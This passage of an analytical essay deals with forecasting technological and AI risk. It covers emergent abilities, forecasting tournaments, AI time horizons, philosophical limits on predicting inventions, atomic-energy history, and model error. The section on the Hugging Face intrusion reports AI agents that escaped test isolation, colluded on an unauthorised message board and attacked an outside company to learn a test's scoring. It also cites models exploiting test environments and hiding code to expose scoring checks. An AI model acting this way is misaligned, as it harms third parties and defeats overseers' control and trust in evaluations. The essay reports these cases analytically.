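### Abrupt abilities

In 2022 many researchers thought that particular AI abilities were unpredictable in principle. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined emergent abilities as those absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models scored close to zero up to a certain size and improved sharply beyond it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have predicted that larger models would fail too.

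Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a ten-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently, gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 per cent accuracy per digit, it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent accuracy, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Giving credit for each digit would show gradual improvement throughout.

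Later work supported part of each view. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until text prediction passed a certain point, even under scoring that gave partial credit. Smoother scoring can therefore give forecasters earlier warning, but not for every task. Anyone who needs the whole answer will also still see a jump. A program that needs ten steps to break into a computer is useless if it gets only nine right, so the danger can arrive suddenly even when the underlying skill grows slowly.

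### How the forecasters did

People might forecast better than trend curves do, because they can use knowledge that the curves leave out. The largest test of this was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead, and specialists in dangers such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. Participants exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading others.

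The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in the tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20 and 9 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds.

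Spread evenly over 78 years, a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe is about 1 in 350 a year and a 9 per cent risk about 1 in 830. The safeguard that costs 1 per cent of world output breaks even at about 1 in 500. If it could prevent all such catastrophes, the experts' median would justify it and the superforecasters' median would not, and this after months of paid argument between the two groups. (In practice it would prevent only some of them, because the forecasts include natural disasters.)

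Neither median is a neutral reading of the evidence. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with extinction, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute, commenting personally, thought the format affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had measured by how much.

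The institute later scored the short-run questions whose deadlines had passed. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard AI tests, the superforecasters by a wider margin.

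These results give little basis for deciding whose extinction estimate to trust, because the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. They expected similar technology but disagreed about how it would affect the world.

Forecasts of general AI have stayed far apart since. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a new panel about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted dates had moved later even as test scores rose. In July 2026 they were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a more demanding version. Much of the gap between 2028 and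 2050 comes from the questions' different definitions of general AI.

Individual forecasters who follow the field closely have missed in both directions:

- Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had found the case for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. It could have meant 8-hour horizons by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's tests at the time. For 2026 he expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to thezvi, and METR's estimate for Anthropic came out near two.
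- A METR researcher made forecasts in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 by the end of the year. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the researcher called the software forecasts much too conservative.
- A forecast based on data up to April 2026 concerned models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. It put their horizon at 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, was probably already between 15 and 40 minutes.

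Recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates. Moving every predicted date earlier would be a risky correction, since anyone who had done so at the start of 2025 would have overshot. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that interprets the January figures as tenfold growth a year, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly raise the share of computing power they devote to one kind of training. METR's November results show no such slowdown on tasks that a computer can check, but the prediction covers another year.

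Forecasts can also move a long way on little public evidence. After METR's report on Anthropic, several prominent forecasters brought their dates forward. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of superintelligence capable of fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and warns that some people are overreacting. He adds that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the date dramatically, which is a reason to distrust any single date, including his.

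### From a score to a harm

Even if a forecast of test scores is exactly right, a regulator still has to work out what models can do outside the test, and then what people, or the models themselves, will do with that ability.

AI agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer such as running programs, seem to succeed less often on real work than on test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real internal research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, estimated success rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. METR's fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 implies about 70 per cent on a three-hour task. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different companies' models, but METR has warned that its test tasks are tidier than real work, so a lower success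 rate on OpenAI's tasks would be expected.

The success of OpenAI's agents depended on the type of work as well as its length, so no single time horizon describes their performance across different types of work. They succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those for launching them, and 25 per cent of those for writing the software that runs finished models.

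In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from OpenAI's and Google's data that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate how long a real research task AI can handle. He adds that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete with 80 per cent reliability in its internal data grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. He is persuasive that the forecasts overestimate present ability, but four months is a short period for judging a growth rate, and success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks still rose from 13 to 35 per cent between March and October. A regulator could reasonably use the benchmark trend as an early indicator and company figures as the better guide to present ability, if companies keep publishing them.

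The second step has no trend line. The damage from a model's hacking skill depends on who can use the model, how many of them want to cause harm, how quickly defenders repair their software, and whether the model stays within its instructions. METR's horizon measures none of these. Better models can also help defenders more than attackers, in which case harm would fall as the score rose.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

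In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

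A forecaster who knew every horizon and index score for July in advance would not have learned from them that the agents would cooperate, leave the test environment, or target Hugging Face.

The general kind of event was easier to predict. OpenAI's September 2024 safety report on its model o1 describes a hacking exercise in which the target computer failed to start. The model found a wrongly configured control system in the test environment and used it to get the answer. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published about two weeks before the intrusion, describes the model hiding code in its submissions to reveal a test's secret scoring checks. A reader of both reports could have predicted that capable agents would sometimes attack the scoring system instead of doing the task, and that poor isolation would let them reach things outside the test.

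METR did not see its results as a sign of imminent danger. It thought limited capability was still the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control. It also took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested OpenAI would detect worse tendencies too. But it warned that later models might learn to evade monitoring.

Turning the general warning into a probability would have been much harder. Suppose earlier tests had shown a single agent breaking out once in a thousand runs. If 1,200 agents acted independently, the chance of at least one breakout would be 70 per cent, and the expected number of breakouts would be 1.2. In fact, about 700 agents took part in the attack. They were sharing what they found, so one agent's discovery made the next more likely to join in, and tests of agents working alone would not have revealed that effect.

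## Inventions that nobody has yet conceived

Forecasters of solar prices and AI test scores already know what they are forecasting. Bostrom's urn may also hold inventions that nobody has thought of, and some philosophers argue that forecasting these is logically impossible.

### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

Karl Popper gave the best-known version of this argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against the idea that history follows laws from which people can work out its future course. He reasoned as follows:

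- The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
- Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
- Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

He concluded from this that there can be no science of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that "historicism", the search for one, is misconceived.

Few people dispute that knowledge affects history. The key step in Popper's argument, as an article on Mises Wire observes, is the premise that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper reasoned that if people knew today what they will only discover tomorrow, they would already have discovered it. He also claimed to have proved that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results, because it would get the answer too late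 for it to be a prediction. He applied this to societies of scientists who learn from one another. An outside observer who knew more than everyone in the society might still predict its discoveries, but regulators have no such observer to consult.

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a conversation between two people in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict an invention that consists mainly of a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires having the concept.

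Popper's premise covers every kind of scientific discovery, while MacIntyre's argument covers only new concepts. Popper's broader claim has apparent counterexamples. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted that someone would find an element to fill the gap below aluminium in his periodic table, with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density about six times that of water. Four years later a French chemist discovered gallium, which has an atomic weight of 69.7 and a density 5.9 times that of water.

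Popper could reply that Mendeleev had already made much of the discovery himself. That reply is fair, but it makes the premise true almost by definition, since anything someone predicts in enough detail then counts as already known. A regulator therefore needs to ask how much detail she can do without.

### Forecasting without the concept

MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could have said that somebody would probably find a way to move heavy stones with fewer people. That prediction describes what an invention will do but not how it works. Many dangers can be described clearly in the same way, such as "a cheap method by which a few people could kill millions", and Bostrom defines a black ball like this. Under Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments, a regulator can still name the event she fears, but she can't estimate its probability as an engineer would, by examining a design and asking how hard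 it would be to build.

A forecaster can also predict how often new things will appear without knowing what they will be. The patent office can plan how many examiners to hire this way, and the Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. But these forecasts of quantity don't distinguish harmless inventions from dangerous ones.

Physical limits apply even to devices that nobody has imagined. In 1824 the engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the greatest possible efficiency of any engine that runs on heat. In modern terms, if the engine takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives it off at a lower temperature T₂, both measured from absolute zero, it can turn at most

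1 − T₂/T₁

of the heat into work. An engine running between 800 and 300 degrees above absolute zero therefore cannot exceed 62.5 per cent, whatever its design.

Limits can also rule out dangers, but only for the processes they cover. Chemical bonds limit how much energy each tonne of ordinary explosive can release, so a chemical bomb as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima would have weighed roughly 15,000 tonnes. Someone in 1930 could have concluded that no aircraft would ever carry a bomb that could destroy a city. This would have been correct for chemical explosives, but nuclear weapons draw on a different source of energy.

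Popper did not reject all forecasts about society. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him as saying that his argument is compatible with predicting that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions". The argument rules out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge could affect what they describe. A regulator can still forecast that more states will acquire nuclear bombs if enriching uranium becomes much cheaper, but she will have more trouble estimating the probability that someone will discover a cheaper way to do it.

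### Atomic energy before the bomb

Atomic energy is a hard case for both sides of this argument, because someone predicted it decades in advance and a leading expert dismissed it just before the decisive idea.

In 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy calculated that radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical change in the same weight of material, and perhaps a million times as much. Soddy explained the implications in a popular book, which H. G. Wells used for his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. In the novel, a scientist learns in 1933 how to make heavy elements release their energy. Atomic engines follow, and in a war in the 1950s airmen drop atomic bombs on cities by hand.

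Wells correctly predicted the atomic bomb's energy source, its military use and even its name. But his bombs explode for weeks, whereas real ones release their energy in under a millionth of a second. He also imagined that a man could carry enough of the material in a handbag to wreck half a city, and that small groups of malcontents could obtain it, which is close to Bostrom's "easy nukes". In reality the energy was much harder to get at, which is why the bomb was a grey ball instead of a black one in Bostrom's terms.

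When Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" in September 1933, he was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. A proton that hit a nucleus could release far more energy than it carried, but almost all the protons missed, so the process used much more energy than it produced. He was right about that method, but he wrongly extended the conclusion to methods that nobody had thought of.

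Leo Szilard thought of one the next day, by his own later account. His idea depended on the neutron, which James Chadwick had identified the year before. A neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number would double at every step. After 80 doublings there would be about 1.2 × 10^24 neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

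Szilard didn't know which element would do this, or whether any would. He patented the idea, had the British Admiralty keep the patent secret, and spent years testing the wrong elements. In December 1938 he told the Admiralty that the patent was no longer worth keeping. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported evidence that neutrons had split uranium. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might be breaking apart, but hardly anyone pursued the idea.

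Early in 1939 Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. His colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi answered ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Within weeks, experiments in New York and Paris had found the extra neutrons.

People still did not know how much uranium a bomb would need. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated about 40 tonnes of ordinary uranium oxide, far too much for an aircraft to carry. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated about 600 grams of the rare form uranium-235. The actual figure for a bare sphere of uranium-235 is around 50 kilograms, about eighty times the Frisch and Peierls estimate.

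| Claim | Who made it | What a probability could rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms store vastly more energy than chemical fuels | Rutherford and Soddy, 1903 | Measurements of radioactive materials |
| People will release this energy at will | Wells, 1914 (Rutherford disagreed in 1933) | Opinion, since nobody had a method |
| Neutrons could release it in a chain reaction | Szilard, 1933 | Whether a suitable element existed, which nobody knew |
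| Uranium might be suitable | Fermi, early 1939, at about 10 per cent | The recent discovery that uranium splits |
| A bomb needs a small amount of uranium-235 | Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | A calculation from rough measurements |

A careful reader of Soddy in 1914 could have been almost certain that atoms contained the energy, but had no good way to choose between, say, a 5 and a 50 per cent chance that anyone would release it within forty years. Nobody could base a probability on specific evidence until 1939, about six years before the first bomb. Even then, Fermi's number was a judgement about one physical question, and it left most of the uncertainty about who could build a bomb.

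Wells's choice of 1933 is weak evidence that novelists can date inventions, because he made many forecasts and people remember the ones that came true. His novel also influenced the event it described. Ćirković points out in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that it inspired Szilard, who had read it before his famous walk. Szilard later said that because he had read Wells, he understood what a chain reaction would mean and wanted his patent kept secret. So the forecast was useful to at least one person trying to control the technology, although nobody could have given it a reliable probability.

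### Uses that nobody can list

The physicists were at least arguing about one known store of energy. Stuart Kauffman, whose idea of the "adjacent possible" underlies the urn with triggering, claims more generally that nobody can list in advance all the uses people will find for things.

Kauffman's favourite example is a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape off putty, and someone could tie it to a stick and spear fish with it. No rule lets us derive the next use from the earlier ones, and the uses have no natural order in which to work through them. Kauffman thinks evolution is similar. The swim bladder, which keeps a fish at a steady depth, probably evolved from the lungs of earlier fish, and he argues that nobody studying those lungs could have listed this among their possible future functions.

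Kauffman contrasts the evolution of organisms and technologies with tossing a coin. Someone about to toss a coin 1,000 times can't say which sequence of heads and tails will come up, but can describe all 2^1000 possible sequences and give each a probability. There is no such list of future organisms or technologies. Kauffman concludes that there is no sample space, and that without one nobody can define a probability.

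He is right about the list, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Any event that someone can describe, together with its absence, forms a complete sample space. The classes harmless, harmful and ruinous, like Bostrom's three colours, cover every invention, including the fish spear. But a regulator loses the usual means of assigning probabilities to them. There is no reason to treat the three classes as equally likely, as there is with sequences of fair coin tosses, and the record of past inventions contains no ruinous ones to count.

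Kauffman's argument also applies to things that already exist, because the harm an invention does depends on its uses and side effects, which may go unnoticed. In 1928 chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants, largely because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Anyone sorting inventions by danger would have called them harmless, or even protective. In 1974 two other chemists showed that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer.

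The classes are also too broad for some purposes, because "ruinous" covers everything from Bostrom's threshold to extinction. The safeguard that costs 1 per cent of world output breaks even at a yearly chance of ruin of 1 in 500 if ruin costs five years of output, and at 1 in 50,000 if it costs the equivalent of 500 years.

### A probability for everything else

Regulators usually have a list of named dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. If a regulator estimates which technology will cause the next catastrophe, and her probabilities for the named dangers add up to 100 per cent, she has given no chance to a danger she has not thought of. The standard remedy is to add a catch-all entry for "something not on this list".

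The catch-all's probability is hard to choose. She might give the three named dangers and the catch-all equal shares of 25 per cent. If she then lists toxins and bacteria separately from other engineered diseases, the catch-all's equal share can fall to 20 or 17 per cent, although she has learned nothing about unknown dangers.

Evidence doesn't easily correct a bad choice. To update a probability on new evidence, she has to know how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose doctors investigating an outbreak give a 90 per cent chance to a list of known causes and 10 per cent to something unheard of. A test comes back with a result that would occur 20 per cent of the time if one of the known causes were responsible. Nobody can say how often an unheard-of cause would produce it. If never, the catch-all falls to zero. If always, it rises to

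0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2),

or 36 per cent. The same test result could therefore make the doctors much more or much less worried about an unknown cause.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all covering literally everything else makes sense. To define "everything else", a person would need a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones she can describe, and she wants a catch-all because she lacks that set. They prefer a "subjective catch-all", which stands only for the possibilities she suspects she has left out. This idea is vague, but so are many ordinary ones. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work can allow for "some unusual road incident" without imagining a particular one, such as an attack by magpies.

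Steele and Stefánsson's main example is a proposal to cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policy-maker might prefer to do it in every outcome she can describe and still decide against it because she fears outcomes she can't describe. They point out that her decision is consistent with maximising expected value and reflects how bad she thinks the unknown outcomes are.

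However, her refusal doesn't reveal the probability she gives to the outcomes she can't describe. Suppose the particles would leave the world 10 units better off in every outcome she can describe, and she gives a 5 per cent chance to the rest. She should refuse if she expects the particles to leave the world more than 190 units worse off in those cases, because 0.95 × 10 = 0.05 × 190. If she gives the unknown outcomes only a 1 per cent chance, the threshold is 990 units. An observer therefore can't tell whether she refused because she thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely or because she thinks an unlikely one would be very bad.

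She still needs some basis for these numbers. Steele and Stefánsson suggest looking at earlier surprises, and say she might judge the catch-all harmful because the unforeseen effects of major technologies have disrupted nature and society. Their examples are more mixed. Early industrialists did not foresee that their methods would warm the planet. But when Iceland built its first hydroelectric plant in 1904, the country's leaders did not know that avoiding coal would help the climate. In the 1920s Australia released a moth that successfully controlled prickly pear, an invasive cactus, although other imported species later became pests.

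Past experience is a better guide to where surprises are likely. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people should expect more surprises when an action is new or the situation is unusually complex. A regulator can therefore give the catch-all more weight for putting particles in the upper atmosphere than for a new kind of bicycle, even if she can't defend an exact figure for either.

### Revising beliefs when a new possibility appears

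Sooner or later someone thinks of one of the missing possibilities, and people have to adjust their old probabilities to include it. Ordinary Bayesian learning is a rule for revising beliefs after learning that something already considered is true, so it doesn't cover a possibility that people have only just thought of.

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for revising probabilities when someone becomes aware of new actions, new consequences or new links between them. In ordinary learning, a person removes the possibilities that have turned out false and scales up the probabilities of the rest, keeping their ratios the same. Karni and Vierø's rule reverses this by scaling down the probabilities of the old possibilities when a new one appears, again keeping their ratios the same.

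Suppose air-raid planners in 1932 think there is a 60 per cent chance that gas will be the main killer in the next war and a 40 per cent chance that it will be fire. Then they hear about atomic bombs and give them a 10 per cent chance. Under the rule, gas falls to 54 per cent and fire to 36, so gas is still one and a half times as likely as fire.

The planners had to find the 10 per cent themselves. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that the rule does not fully determine the new probabilities, and they propose a further assumption to narrow them down. This is a serious gap for a regulator, because she usually most wants to know the probability of the newly noticed danger.

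Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that even the part the rule does determine can be wrong. In one example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house when she had said she was working late, and he concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning his birthday party, which had not occurred to him. The rule tells him to keep the ratio between the probabilities of an affair and an innocent friendship unchanged, but he should now think an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship. The new possibility is a better explanation of what he saw, so it changes how he interprets the old ones.

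A numerical example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani shows the problem. Someone is about to toss a fair British ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Heads, tails and "lion" each have a probability of one half, since tails and lion are the same outcome. Then you learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. If heads and tails must stay equally likely, both remain at one half. If heads and lion must also stay equally likely, lion remains at one half too, which leaves Stonehenge with a probability of zero. The rule can therefore preserve both ratios only if you ignore what you have just learned.

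The air-raid planners could face the same difficulty. If they think an enemy with atomic bombs would stop producing gas but keep producing incendiaries, learning about the bombs should make them consider a gas attack less likely relative to a fire attack. An important invention often changes the prospects of older ones, so the rule is least reliable for the most important inventions.

Defenders of the rule have several possible replies. One is that these cases combine two steps, first noticing a possibility and then learning from it in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson reject this because they see no separate event that would explain the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process differently. He thinks people first have to work out how the new possibility changes their picture of the old ones, and only then assign probabilities. He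 takes Mahtani's cases to show that the first stage needs its own theory. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the original model so that a discovery can rule out things people previously thought possible. Schipper (2025) allows a new idea to make someone replace her old set of probabilities if she was not fully confident in it.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that there is a general rule for which beliefs people should keep when they learn of a new possibility. In their view, the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities should stay the same when the new one is irrelevant to comparing them, and people have to judge case by case whether it is. They do propose a rule for people who expect to learn of new possibilities but don't know what these will be. A person's present probability for an event should equal the average of the probabilities she thinks she might hold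 later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

For example, a regulator expects that research over the next five years will reveal some new kind of weapon. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will raise her estimate of the danger to 5.5 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance that her estimate will end up at 0.5 per cent. Her estimate today should be

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1 per cent.

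Someone who puts the probability at 0.1 per cent now but expects, on average, to put it higher later is being inconsistent. Steele and Stefánsson show that she would accept a series of bets that each seemed fair to her but together guaranteed a loss.

Regulators can use this to check official reassurances, since an agency can't reasonably call a risk negligible while planning for the alarm it expects the next discovery to cause. But the rule applies only when she can say what her later estimates might be, and when the only change will be her greater awareness. It also tests only whether her estimates are consistent with each other. She could have satisfied it just as well by putting the chance of a frightening discovery at 1 per cent instead of 10, and her present estimate at 0.55 per cent.

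### Mapping technology before anyone builds it

Ćirković thinks regulators should try to reduce their ignorance instead of refining the probabilities they use to describe it. He suggests that people look into the urn of possible inventions, find the black balls (the dangerous technologies) and leave them there. They would need a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, which show what players must invent before they can build something else. Analysts could then mark the dangerous branches and decide which research to avoid.

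Part of his case rests on exploratory engineering, which he describes, quoting Armstrong and Sandberg, as "the art of figuring out what techniques are compatible with known physics" and within reach of future scientists. Spaceflight shows how this can work. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation for a rocket's change in speed:

Δv = u × ln(M/m),

where u is the speed of the exhaust, M is the mass of the rocket with its fuel, and m is the mass without it. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and the air. Hydrogen burned with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. The rocket must therefore weigh about 8.5 times as much full as empty. This is difficult but not absurd, and Tsiolkovsky could argue that rockets would be able to leave the Earth more than fifty years before one reached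 orbit.

Exploratory engineering can show that some devices are possible, and physical laws can rule out others. Many devices may fall into neither group, and exploratory engineering doesn't reveal how many. The atomic bomb was one of these in 1933. Nobody could have calculated from the physics of the day that uranium splits when a neutron hits it, and chemists discovered this by experiment. If exploratory engineering identifies ten dangerous technologies, there are therefore at least ten black balls, but this doesn't give us a probability that there are more.

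Bostrom had written that giving up dangerous technologies looks "exceedingly unpromising" in general. Ćirković defends his proposal by replying that repairing a car looks equally unpromising to someone who knows nothing about cars, since any of its tens of thousands of parts might have failed. A good mechanic finds the fault because he has a mental map of what the parts do and which tend to wear out. He doesn't need a complete description of every part, and some of his knowledge may be purely intuitive.

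The mechanic analogy correctly implies that people can act on a rough map, and that a regulator can identify a technology's critical steps without knowing every detail. But the mechanic's map comes from experience with a machine that already exists. The factory has made thousands of copies, other mechanics have repaired the same faults, and the manufacturer can supply a list of parts. Nobody has comparable experience of technologies that don't exist. A closer comparison would be asking the mechanic which part will fail most often in the cars of 2080. He could reasonably say that moving parts will wear and that brakes will have to get rid of heat, but he could not name a component that nobody has invented.

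Ćirković anticipates something like this objection. He argues that it must always be possible to map technology, unlike abstract science or art, because every branch develops through steps that engineers can explain in terms of established or neighbouring technologies. Engineers can usually explain a step this way after it has been taken. Before then, many next steps are possible from the neighbouring technologies, and some of the ones people take are unlikely. In the patent records that Kwon and colleagues studied, 12 per cent of the new connections between technologies were ones their model had never rated as likely.

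Ćirković also considers the criticism that the map is too complex to make, and answers that people have often been wrong to call things impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Orville Wright said that no flying machine would fly from New York to Paris, and John von Neumann suggested in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. He concludes that the burden of proof lies on anyone who says the map is impossible.

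These examples support his point about impossibility, but they also count against relying on the map. Wright and von Neumann were leading experts on aircraft and computers, the people a map-maker would have consulted, and they failed to foresee the next few decades of their own fields. A regulator doesn't need proof that mapping is impossible to hesitate to rely on it. If she means to treat an unmarked area as safe, the people who drew the map should have to show how much it leaves out. They could test this by drawing a map using only what was known at some past date and counting how many later inventions appear on it.

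A detailed map might also create some of the danger it is meant to prevent. Ćirković would leave the black balls in the urn, but describing an invention fully enough can amount to inventing it, as MacIntyre's forecaster discovered. This matters little for a weapon that needs a large factory, since knowing that a hydrogen bomb is possible doesn't enable anyone to make one at home. But if anyone could make a weapon from common materials, a full description would give them most of what they needed. The map-makers would have to keep such entries secret, even from the people who most needed to avoid those inventions.

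A less complete map would avoid some of this difficulty, and would still be useful if it listed dangers that depend on facts nobody has yet established. Szilard's secret patent, for example, described what would happen if some element gave off more neutrons than it absorbed, without identifying the element. An official who read it in 1934 would have had no reliable probability for the bomb, but she would have known which measurements to watch. She might have asked physicists to count the neutrons whenever they bombarded a heavy element. Fermi's group was already bombarding uranium that year, but nobody asked them to count the neutrons.

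## When the risk model itself may be wrong

Once scientists understand how a danger would work, they can build a model of it and calculate how likely it is. If they calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world, the chance that they made a mistake is usually far greater than that, so the result alone isn't enough for a regulator to consider the matter closed.

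### Adding the chance of a mistake

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for model error, the possibility that the theory, the assumptions or the arithmetic behind a probability is wrong. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The catastrophe could happen whether or not the argument is sound, so its total probability is

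P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given". A risk report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that figure is 10^−9, the argument has a 10^−3 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe would be 10^−4 if it did. Then

P(X) ≈ 10^−9 + 10^−4 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−7.

The risk is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is flawed. Better measurements within the same model would hardly change the total. A proof that the catastrophe is impossible would not eliminate the risk either, since the proof could be flawed too.

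The correction matters only when the calculated risk is very small. If the calculation had given 10 per cent, the same two figures would have changed it to 9.99 per cent. They would also not change the case for the safeguard that breaks even at a yearly risk of 1 in 500. But if a legislature sets a limit of one in a million, the correction can change whether a project meets it. In the example Ord and colleagues use, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is 10^−3, and the total risk is just over one in a million. A project whose calculated risk was a thousand times below the limit would then exceed it.

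Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers take the laws of gravity as their theory. Their model specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculation works out the path. If all three must be right, the chance that the argument is sound is

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation).

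The argument behind a risk estimate depends on a theory, a model and a calculation. If each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the argument has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong. Scientists have made mistakes at every stage. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years from its rate of heat loss, not knowing that radioactivity supplies additional heat. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

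### How often careful work goes wrong

Evidence on error rates comes from several fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the biomedical papers in one large database, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1 to 2 per cent of the time when they administer drugs. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, and audits of working spreadsheets found errors in around 88 per cent of them. From the hospital figures, Ord and colleagues conclude that a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is not unreasonable.

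Many of these errors do no harm. A rounding mistake rarely reverses a conclusion, and a spreadsheet with a wrong cell can still give a sensible answer. But retraction counts understate the problem because they miss flaws nobody has noticed. None of the figures comes from assessments of catastrophic risk. People who write those assessments probably check their work more carefully than most, but they may also badly want a particular answer. The evidence therefore makes a flaw rate of one in a billion very hard to defend, but it doesn't establish a rate of one in a thousand.

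### The colliders

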